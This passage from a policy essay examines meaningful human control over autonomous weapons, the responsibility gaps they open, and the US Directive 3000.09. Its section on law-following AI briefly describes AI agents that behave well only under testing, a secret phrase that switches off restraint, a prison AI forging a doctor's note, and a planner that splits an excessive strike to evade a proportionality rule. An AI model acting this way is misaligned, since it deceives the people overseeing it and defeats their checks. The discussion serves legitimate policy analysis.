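They also identify a deeper disagreement about whether human control is only a means of obeying the existing laws of war or a separate requirement. If engineers built an autonomous weapon that always obeyed those laws, people who hold the first view would have no reason to object to it, while those who hold the second would still want to ban it.

### Tracking and tracing

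In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their definition of control on theories of free will. They build on the view that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help an injured neighbour sees the reason to help, but the phobia prevents them from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and ask whether the whole process meets two conditions.

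One condition, which they call tracking, is that the weapon must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is what the weapon would do if the facts were different, so one good result does not prove that it meets the condition. For example, it would have to detect children in a courtyard and hold fire if they were there, and report correctly if they were not. They illustrate failure with a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Miller's rule about light-blue uniforms would fail the same test.

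The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of the attack, just as a drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible for having decided to drink.

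Under the tracing condition, control can be lost even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know exactly what the weapon gets wrong but think the commander is responsible for how it is used. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had too little training to know the weapon's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody here satisfies the condition. Better ethics on either side would help little, because the programmers do not feel responsible for a decision that is not theirs, and the commander lacks knowledge.

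They doubt that official procedures alone would solve this. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would need to consider before launching an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators are trained. A busy general might sign a form confirming all this without understanding it.

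The two conditions do not guarantee that an attack is right. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and the killing traces back to someone who understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they define control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable behaviour. They also leave open how reliable the tracking has to be and whose reasons matter most, so a manufacturer and a human-rights lawyer could apply their test to the same drone and reach opposite answers.

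### Matching control to the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) wanted rules that an army could apply. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they give the human three roles. As "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As "accountability attractor", the person has enough control for a court to hold them responsible for a crime. As "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a human being, who can appreciate what killing means, makes the decision to kill.

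How much control these roles require depends on the case, so the model uses five levels, adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that settles the target | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can override or abort |
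| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission's goals beforehand, then nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon, but states could agree on exceptions in the form of "if–then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control. For example, if a weapon only shoots down incoming rockets and shells, level 4 may be enough, because there is no time for more control and no person is the target. Level 3 may be enough against a fixed military target that planners have already chosen, since someone only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It may also be enough against people in a desert or on the high seas if no civilians are there, though someone still has to check whether the people are wounded or surrendering.

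Weapons that loiter, circling over an area until a target appears, call for more human control. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, during which the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school. Machine learning and swarming also call for more control because they make a weapon harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the human has in effect chosen the target, as when an officer fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks.

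The history of Brimstone, a British missile, supports their caution about wars among civilians. An early version searched for targets by itself inside a box that its user had drawn. British commanders fighting insurgents in Afghanistan could not use it that way because drawing a box was not enough under their own rules of engagement, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

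An operator at level 2 could still choose carelessly from a list, so Amoroso and Tamburrini also require training against automation bias, and software that can explain its suggestions in terms people understand. In their earlier paper, they conceded that most deep neural networks could not do this, and concluded that a weapon that could not explain its suggestions was incompatible with meaningful control. Taken literally, this would exclude much of the recognition software that drones now carry, even when a person chooses every target.

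### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its user

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, focuses on the uncertainty that arises because an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings. The user must still be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects and exercise judgement over the particular attack. Boulanin and colleagues group the ways of achieving this into three kinds, and think most situations would need all three.

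Some limits apply to the weapon itself. Its designers can restrict it to a type of object that only armies use, such as tanks, and its users can load a list of schools and hospitals it must not strike. They can also choose a smaller charge, confine the weapon to a certain area, and program it to stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves that area. They can shorten its search time, which matters because the longer it searches, the more the scene may differ from the one its user assessed.

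Other limits apply to the weapon's surroundings. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships to stay out, and an army can put fences and signs around a minefield. But in a town, an army could hardly keep people away from every street that a drone might search. Warning residents would also tell the insurgents where the drone was going.

The remaining controls concern the user, who needs a good view of the scene, a working link, and enough time to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon requiring human approval can be autonomous in practice if the person approves the software's proposals without scrutiny. They also expect the enemy to jam the link. If the weapon depends on supervision to be safe, its other limits have to be strict enough to protect civilians when supervision fails.

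Weapons aimed at people need the most supervision. A soldier can surrender in a second, and a civilian can start or stop taking part in the fighting, so limits on place and time are unlikely to be enough. Boulanin and colleagues think that a human in or on the loop will probably be necessary in all such cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) later went further in its official position. It warned of a "loss of human control and judgement" and called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those too unpredictable to control, and to limit the others. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer their own default, which requires a person to choose a new weapon's targets until states agree otherwise, because it also covers weapons nobody has thought of yet.

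### Deciding before the launch

All these designs are hard to apply when events move too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests making the decision earlier, through an advance control directive. Before deployment, the people with authority would set out what an autonomous system may do in given circumstances and accept responsibility for it, much as patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to choose.

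They would first have to get to know the system through trials, exercises and simulations. A simulation could slow down a defence against cyberattacks enough for people to examine each decision, or compress weeks of an underwater drone's patrol into an afternoon. It could also run a swarm through many risky situations and show commanders how the results varied. This has an advantage over supervising in real time, because people reason better when they have time to deliberate. Devitt describes the result as command, which does not require constant direct control.

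The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient decides about their own body, while the officer who signs a control directive decides about strangers who have not consented. A doctor can also interpret an unclear instruction or notice that circumstances have changed, but a weapon can only apply the instruction as its software represents it. Devitt proposes a method for drawing up directives but does not set limits for particular weapons. Her proposal depends on such systems being predictable enough to satisfy law and ethics, and she leaves open whether they can be.

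A related approach combines two levels of control, operational planning and weapon design. It holds that pilots already control less than people imagine. When a pilot bombs a military compound through thick cloud at night, other people have chosen the target, estimated the civilian harm and selected the bomb. The pilot flies to the release area without seeing the compound, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. If anyone has meaningful control over this attack, it is the organisation. On this view, even a fully autonomous weapon could be under control if planners restrict its mission and designers make it respond to the planners' reasons.

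This is a fair description of a planned strike on a building, and it shows why a human in the cockpit is little proof of meaningful control. But the approach is weakest when a weapon faces situations that planners did not foresee. Defenders of the approach acknowledge that this is a particular problem for robots on the ground, and it is also a problem for any weapon that has to find its target in a town. The Netherlands has argued that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage, but the ICRC has rejected this. Boulanin and colleagues also insist that earlier decisions cannot replace judgement about the specific attack at the time of use.

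### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks advocates of human control overrate humans. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she asks what makes it meaningful for someone to release a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or for someone under great stress to watch a screen in the last seconds before impact. She would rather people certify beforehand that the target is legitimate and that the weapon can be trusted to hit it.

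In one of her cases, from 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. Humans were in the loop throughout, and adding another would probably not have helped.

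Cummings contrasts this with attacks on buildings and bridges. A Tomahawk missile can fly more than 1,000 miles, hit within metres of its aim point, and is not affected by fatigue or fear. She argues that it already outperforms a pilot against well-mapped, stationary targets, so sending a pilot would be less ethical. Her certification has two layers. At the strategic layer, senior people confirm that the target is lawful and state the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, rigorous tests must show that the weapon identifies targets and responds to changing events better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking. Both the manufacturer and the military would have to certify it.

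She did not think autonomous weapons were ready for moving targets. Image-recognition software at the time could misidentify a school bus lying on its side, and vehicles on battlefields are often in odd positions. She wanted humans to identify moving targets until a weapon passed the tests. If one eventually did better than people, she believed armies would be obliged to use it. It might, for example, detect a child in the last seconds and steer away when a human would be too slow.

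Advocates of human control have a good answer to part of this. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, it makes different ones. Researchers have induced image-recognition programs to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do. A person can catch some of these errors, so a machine and a person together might do better than either alone. But the person needs enough time and information to notice the errors, and Cummings doubts they would have it.

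Her other main case also raises a difficulty for her proposal. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the mistake. Cummings replies that responsibility for such an error at least clearly lies with the people who approved the target. That helps an investigator, but it would not have saved the journalists. Nor would a more accurate weapon, since the bomb worked perfectly and the coordinates were wrong.

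Certification can be combined with human control, and most of the other designs also require testing. The disagreement is over whether a weapon that passes its tests may attack without human involvement. Success at a front line is little evidence of how a weapon will perform in a village, so a certificate should state the places and conditions that the tests covered.

### One drone and one town

Suppose that an army believes an insurgent commander is hiding in a town. It has a drone that can circle for two hours, compare the faces below with photographs of him, and dive at a match with a small explosive charge. The commander is a lawful target unless he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. The insurgents can jam the drone's radio. None of the designs gives a figure in metres or minutes, but each implies something about this mission:

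| Design | Target | Area and duration | Time to decide | Power to abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Allowed if a person makes a legal judgement about this attack | Small and short enough for that person to know the setting | Before launch, while the information is current | Required, though another system could do it |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Allowed only if the drone would respond to surrender, injury and bystanders | Wherever the drone reliably does so | No set time, but someone must understand the drone beforehand | Not required in itself |
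| Amoroso and Tamburrini | The drone may suggest him, but a person must choose | Limits help but do not replace the person | Enough to understand the suggestion | No attack without the person's choice |
| Boulanin and colleagues | A person probably has to approve or supervise | Strict limits, plus a no-strike list | Enough to grasp the scene and step in | Required, with an automatic fail-safe |
| ICRC | Forbidden if the drone selects him itself | No limit would make it acceptable | A person must decide on the attack | Cannot make up for autonomous selection |
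| Devitt | As the directive specifies | As the directive specifies | Well before launch, with simulations | As the directive specifies |
| Two levels | Planners choose him, and designers make the drone respond to their reasons | Planners set both | During planning | Not required if both levels work |
| Cummings | A person must identify him until tests show that the drone does it better | Only conditions that the tests covered | Mostly before launch | Not required for a certified drone |

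The limits on area matter because searching a larger area produces more false matches. Suppose 5,000 people live in each square kilometre and the software wrongly matches one person in 10,000 to the commander. If the drone scans everyone in a square 500 metres across, it checks 1,250 people and has about a 12 per cent chance of making at least one false match. If the square is three kilometres across, it checks 45,000 people and makes four or five false matches on average. If the commander has already left the area, every match is false, however accurate the software is.

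Say that after 40 minutes the drone reports a match, a man sitting outside a tea shop with three others. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, it has to wait for a person, who should see the images and learn why the software chose the man. An operator with five seconds and only a percentage would technically satisfy level 2 or 3 but not its purpose. Boulanin and colleagues might also let the drone attack under supervision, if someone was watching closely enough to stop it should the man raise his hands. Cummings would also want a person to identify him, at least until tests in similar towns showed that the drone was better at it. A control directive might have authorised the strike weeks earlier, before anyone knew the man would be outside a tea shop with three others.

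If the insurgents then jam the link, a drone that needs a person's choice can only fly home or keep circling, and the army may lose its target, which is a real military disadvantage. A drone under the two-level approach could carry on if its designers had made it respond to bystanders and to people surrendering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also allow this in principle, though in 2018 they thought no existing robot could do it in such surroundings. Jamming therefore makes the demanding designs easiest to abandon when an army most wants to relax them, because it gives the army a respectable reason to let the drone decide.

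### Where the designs still need a conscientious person

Each design moves some of the burden from the programmer to other people. Someone has to draw the square, and an officer who badly wants the commander dead may draw a large one. Someone has to put the clinic on the no-strike list and notice that it has moved. Whoever signs a control directive must withdraw it if a ceasefire begins. Certification depends on testers who choose realistic streets and accept a failure instead of repeating the test until the drone passes. The operator who sees the man at the tea shop has to be willing to say no. If the same officer draws the square, signs the directive and supervises the operator, one person's bad judgement can defeat all three safeguards.

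Tracing relies most explicitly on conscience because it requires people to feel responsible as well as understand the machine. Training can improve understanding, but a sense of responsibility is harder to test, and a cynical commander could easily claim to have one.

Physical limits depend least on anyone's conscience. A small charge cannot destroy a whole building, whatever the operator intends. A drone with a ten-minute battery can search for only ten minutes, and nobody can extend that with a software update. But these limits apply only to each drone, so an officer can still search a town for two hours by launching twelve drones one after another.

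## What still works when the orders themselves are wrong?

Physical limits go on working when everyone involved has stopped caring, but most other safeguards are people. The obvious way to strengthen them is to add another conscientious person, and this may achieve surprisingly little. Take again a programmer and an operator who each fail to stop one wrongful attack in ten, so that one in a hundred gets past both if they fail independently. Now suppose that in one case in twenty an order overrides them both, because they feel bound to obey it or because they believe the false information behind it. They then fail together in those cases and independently in the rest, so the share of wrongful attacks that gets through is

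0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1²) = 0.0595

or about six in a hundred. The bad order is rare, but it accounts for most of the failures. This also determines which improvements are worth making:

| Change | Wrongful attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.0% |
| Make the programmer and the operator twice as careful | 5.2% |
| Add a third person, as careful as the others, under the same command | 5.1% |
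| Halve the number of overriding orders | 3.5% |
| Add an outsider whom the order cannot reach, but who misses half of all wrongful attacks | 3.0% |

The figures are invented, but whenever shared orders cause most of the failures, an outsider who is right only half the time helps more than a third careful insider. This works only if the order doesn't apply to the outsider. If the same order could silence the outsider too, about 5.5 per cent would still get through.

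### Checks outside the chain of command

Democracies already use this principle against their own officials. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list "multiple independent veto points" among the legal tools that stop unlawful government action before it happens, along with court injunctions and oaths of office. Several checks could play this part for a weapon:

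| Check | Who runs it | What it can stop | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | Usually the government that wants the weapon | Its adoption, or its use in certain conditions | Change the software or the mission after approval |
| Outside testing | A body that neither builds nor uses the weapon | Its purchase or deployment | Submit a version that behaves well only in tests |
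| Two keys in separate chains | Two officials with different superiors | A single attack | Get an order from someone above both |
| Tamper-resistant log | Whoever holds the outside copy | Later concealment | Leave the recorder off, or enter false facts |
| Inspectors | A body with a right of entry | Continued use, if they can suspend it | Keep them out |
| Courts | Judges | Continued use, by injunction | Secrecy, immunity and appeals to military urgency |

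Lawyers review a weapon before it enters service, when nobody is under fire, and a firm lawyer can keep an unlawful one out. But the reviewer normally works for the government acquiring the weapon and examines it before anyone has given a particular order to use it. A lawyer who approves a drone for attacking tanks on open ground has no further say when a commander sends it into a town.

Outside testers are more independent but easier to fool, as Volkswagen's regulators found. O'Keefe and his co-authors warn that an AI system's test questions can leak into its training data, and that the test cases may not resemble real ones. Drone testers would therefore need to keep the test scenes secret, film some of them in places like those where the army will fight, and check that the army actually uses the approved version.

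A second key can stop an individual attack. Around 1960, a British officer controlled the launch of the Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England and an American officer controlled the warheads, so neither government could fire a missile alone. When both keyholders answer to the same superior, as in the override that Arkin designed, the second key protects against a rogue officer but not against a bad order. For a drone, the second key could belong to a legal officer whose promotion depends on somebody outside the operation, and who examines the intelligence before hearing what the commander wants.

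Getting a second person's approval takes time. The philosopher Sparrow predicted in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies would eventually drop even a single human approval, because combat was getting faster and enemies would attack the radio links. Jamming in Ukraine has since confirmed his prediction about the radio links. A second approval is therefore unsuitable for stopping an incoming missile. It suits a planned strike on a house much better, since a delay of a few minutes seldom matters much to the attacker.

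Logs can't stop an attack, but they can make it harder to lie about it afterwards. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so altering one entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the weapon regularly sends its latest fingerprint to an inspector outside the army, nobody can rewrite the record without being detected. But the method protects only what the machine recorded. If an officer falsely tells the software that a courtyard is empty, the log will preserve the false entry. A drone with no antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, cannot send anything, and an explosion may destroy its memory.

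Inspectors could compare such a log with what they find on the ground, if the army lets them in. Judges are outside the chain of command, but they need somebody to bring a case, and the family of a farmer killed by a drone might never learn which country it belonged to. Even when a case reaches court, judges may defer to the military, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation during a war.

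Miller tries to improve decisions from inside the army by dividing the work among several people. In his example, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, an analyst decides whether he is, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The analyst must make an independent judgement, and the operator ought to refuse if firing would be unlawful. This is better than one person doing all three jobs, since an analyst who does not have to produce a strike has less reason to conclude that there is a bomb. But the analyst's finding reaches the operator only through the commander, and a commander who wants the man dead can present a doubtful finding as certain. Miller's design would be harder to defeat if the analyst also sent the finding directly to the operator, and if somebody other than the commander decided the analyst's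 next posting.

### The freedom to hold fire

Autonomous weapons remove a check that no institution had to design, the human choice to spare a lawful target. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that such weapons might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They still object, because those laws permit soldiers to attack enemy combatants but never require it. A soldier, or someone further up the chain of command, can always choose not to attack. If a machine attacks every target it is allowed to, attacking becomes routine rather than a choice.

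The main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

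Orwell showed restraint rather than disobedience, since nobody had ordered him to shoot that particular man. Shany and Shereshevsky are therefore defending the ability to decline a lawful shot, which differs from the duty to refuse a criminal order and mostly protects enemy soldiers. The two are related because an army that relies on people who can decline a lawful shot also has people who can decline an unlawful one, as Hugh Thompson's crew showed when they protected villagers from fellow American soldiers.

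Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on human choice itself rather than compassion, because soldiers also feel anger and a desire for revenge. As long as a person decides, the outcome stays open, and the man being targeted can hope to be spared. They would value even a decision to spare him on a whim. This is the least convincing part of their argument. Soldiers also kill prisoners on a whim, and a rule that makes a machine spare a man saves his life just as well as a soldier's impulse would.

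Their point about permission is stronger because it has practical consequences. If soldiers spare some lawful targets and machines spare none, replacing soldiers with machines will increase the killing even if the machines never break the law. Arkin treated soldiers' reluctance to shoot as a problem for armies, but it also limits how much violence a commander can get from a given number of troops.

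Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their objection might not hold if machines greatly reduced the suffering in war. They also allow that engineers might one day build weapons that hold back as people sometimes do, though they see little sign that states plan to. Such a weapon could save lives if, for example, a programmer set it not to fire on unarmed soldiers who are running away. But the commander would know about this setting and could switch it off before an offensive, whereas Orwell's officers could not control what he pitied.

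### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Some lawyers think the machines themselves could refuse unlawful orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) starts from an example that US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor used in a dissent, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human members would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Machines trained only to be loyal, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call "AI henchmen", would have neither reason to refuse.

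O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that governments should use AI agents in dangerous roles only if the agents are loyal within the limits of the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. It would have legal duties but no rights. The proposal extends an old rule about employees. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the rule to the law of agency, which requires people who act for someone else to obey the law themselves.

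The method differs from Arkin's governor, which required programmers to translate each rule into a logical formula. Language models can read laws as written, look up cases and ask a human lawyer when a question is hard. According to the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop, an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, whereas its 2022 predecessor earned at best a B. A system that plans attacks or draws up target lists could read a treaty, though the recognition software in a cheap drone cannot.

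O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about power at home, such as prosecutions and prisons, though they also mention the military. In war, the worst orders often look legal to the person who receives them. A law-following machine would presumably have refused an order to shoot the villagers in the ditch at My Lai. But like Arkin's governor, it would have had no defence against the false information behind that massacre or the Kabul strike. A commander who knows that a machine refuses illegal orders also has a motive to lie to it. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a machine running a prison forges a doctor's note so that the staff will withhold a prisoner's medicine, and people could deceive a machine in the same way.

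Somebody must also decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the machine act on its prediction of how a court would rule. They would forbid it to count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. But they concede that many rules binding the executive, especially rules about covert strikes, will probably never come before a court. The US president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the rest of the executive branch. A machine that followed the Justice Department's interpretation in 2002 would have accepted waterboarding, but rejecting that interpretation would have meant putting its designers' view of the law above that of elected officials.

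Letting judges make the final decision is also risky, because a ruling by one district judge could change the behaviour of every machine at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from across the country. That would help with American statutes, but it would not settle what counts as a proportionate attack, which allied armies already disagree about.

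*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems might also learn to obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. A planning system might, for example, split one excessive bombardment into fifty small attacks, each of which looks proportionate alone. The paper adds that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software.

Even a machine that understands the law well is only as independent as the people who control its software. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a set test, that they follow the law. They acknowledge that an agent might behave well only while testers are watching, or that somebody might build in a secret phrase that turns off its restraint. In their longer article, they also suggest chips that would run only certified agents, so that an official who removed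 the restraint could not run the altered version. This is the most promising part of the proposal in wartime, but only if the army does not control the certificates. A supplier can hardly impose such restraint alone, since the D.C. Circuit has treated trained refusals as manipulation of the product. A legislature would have to impose the requirement and be willing to keep it during a war.

Copies of one program also tend to refuse or comply together. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If 50 copies of a program with the same 5 per cent chance replace them and all respond alike, the chance of any refusal is 5 per cent. People are not fully independent either, and a lone refuser may only slow things down. But O'Keefe and colleagues are right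 that a would-be dictator has to worry about a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce. If the program was very likely to refuse, the machines would be the better safeguard, because all 50 would refuse together. Either way, the outcome would depend almost entirely on one piece of software and on whoever could change it.

### Who answers afterwards?

Sparrow doubts that anyone could fairly be punished for a robot's wrongful attack, so fear of punishment may not make people more careful beforehand. He imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software selected the attack for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for every death, because the relatives are entitled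 to know who decided and why, and because killing people without that accountability treats them like vermin.

Sparrow then considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, the programmers may have been unable to predict what it would do, so Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.

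The commander who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its target, and Sparrow argues that the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish an officer for its decisions.

That leaves the machine. We could dismantle it or cut off its power, but Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering that could move us to pity. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as bad as sending a soldier. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame.

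Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than people often suppose. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time were like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia still fits that description. Somebody who knew roughly what it would look for sent it to a petrol station among apartment buildings, and the drone had no reasons of its own. That person could fairly be held responsible for the result, though it is difficult to find out who it was.

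Philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap for more advanced machines too. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible, because it already distributes responsibility among different ranks. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Consent makes the punishment less unfair, and a general who had to sign might well ask harder questions about the weapon. But the person who signs must be someone a court can try, since a minister with legal immunity would risk very little by signing.

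*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the problem altogether, because it holds that any machine able to make real decisions could also answer for them. If a machine cannot answer for its decisions, they belong to the people who designed and used it. This argument is persuasive about which group is responsible, but a jury would still need to know which of several hundred people did something wrong.

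Miller's answer is more practical. Anyone who deploys a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable is morally responsible for the unjust deaths that result. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Institutions can also close gaps in responsibility in advance by adding duties to people's jobs. For example, an officer whose job includes confirming that a retrained drone has passed its tests can be held responsible for failing to do so.

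This deals well with recklessness, but less well with a careful army whose thoroughly tested weapon does something terrible that nobody foresaw. Sparrow would say that nobody is responsible for any resulting deaths. One could also call them an accident, and he accepts that accidents happen in every war. He considers a weapon unacceptable when it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills, so the dispute depends partly on how often such surprises would occur.

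The law is narrower than any of these theories. Commanders must take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent their forces from committing war crimes and to punish those who do. This doctrine, called command responsibility, is harder to apply to software than to soldiers because it normally requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal. One way to judge this, which Devitt describes in a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, is to ask whether the commander understood the weapon's limits and restricted where and for how long it operated.

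Programmers are even harder to prosecute. The legal scholar Marta Bo has argued that they can be criminally responsible if they controlled the weapon's relevant behaviour and could foresee the risk when they built it. On this view, the delay between writing the code and the killing is not in itself a defence. A programmer who deliberately trained a drone to attack ambulances would be a clear case, but an engineer who set a threshold slightly too low would not, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge and carelessness is rarely enough. War crimes must also be connected to an armed conflict, which is harder to show if the programmer finished work years before the war began.

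Devitt worries that the blame will instead fall on the operator, who is easy to identify, while those who built and introduced the system face little accountability. She calls such operators "cooked apples", meaning good people whom an institution has put in an impossible position. She also thinks people who lack the information or the power to act otherwise are not to blame. By that standard, an operator who has only a name on a screen and twenty seconds to decide might have a good defence.

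Miller would let courts hold a whole unit, as well as individuals, criminally liable for a very bad outcome. The unit could include people who failed to report what they knew, and commanders would normally receive heavier punishments than their subordinates. This might persuade a worried analyst to speak up early, but after a killing it could discourage people from speaking up, because everyone in the unit would have something to lose if the truth came out.

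### Would the threat of prosecution deter anyone?

The threat of prosecution should deter programmers more easily than infantrymen, because programmers have time to think, are not in danger, and would lose a comfortable career if convicted. In 2017, for example, an American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, to 40 months in prison. But the case also shows that the threat is weak, since such cheating was already illegal when the engineers began, and outsiders took nine years to catch them.

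Punishment is less likely in war. Courts-martial convicted few soldiers over My Lai and Abu Ghraib, even though witnesses or photographs connected particular people to particular victims. To convict a programmer, a prosecutor would need the code, the training data and the log of the attack, and the government that ordered the attack would probably hold all three and classify them.

Liability can also encourage a manufacturer to protect itself without making its robots safer. If a warning shifts responsibility from the manufacturer to the army, as Sparrow suggests, the company's lawyers will want a long list of warnings, whether or not the engineers fix the faults. Insurance may further weaken the incentive to fix them. Participants in the Cambridge workshop pointed out that insurers seem to have done little to improve cybersecurity, a comparable field.

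The threat of liability deters even less when machines replace officials. O'Keefe and colleagues report that few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff. In the prison example, the patient could sue a human warden who withheld the medicine, but could not sue an AI warden, because it is not a person, and the state may be immune.

Prosecution would deter programmers most if the prosecutor did not answer to the government that wanted the weapon. An engineer might fear an international court, or arrest while on holiday abroad. The company's own government is less likely to prosecute, because the officials who would have to authorise the case may be the ones who asked for a drone that fires more readily. Engineers who believe their country will win the war and its leaders will protect them have little reason to expect a trial.

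## Do present rules require more than good intentions?

Prosecution comes, if at all, after somebody has died. Rules about design, testing and approval apply earlier, and they can restrain a programmer whose conscience would not do so. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply to them, and governments add their own policies. The United States publishes its main policy, so outsiders can check what it requires.

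### The American directive

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's current version is *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

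This does not mean that a person must approve each attack, though even senior officers have thought so. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise every engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong". The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "operator", but not "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity in the revised text.

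Some vagueness is defensible, because a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone over a market need different amounts of human judgement. But a programmer who wants to know whether an operator needs five seconds or five minutes will find no answer in the directive. Its other requirements are more concrete:

| Measure | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | Nothing | |
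| Limits on time and place | The weapon must keep to what its commander intended, or else stop or ask | How large an area the commander may choose |
| Power to stop the weapon | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Whether the weapon needs a radio link after launch |
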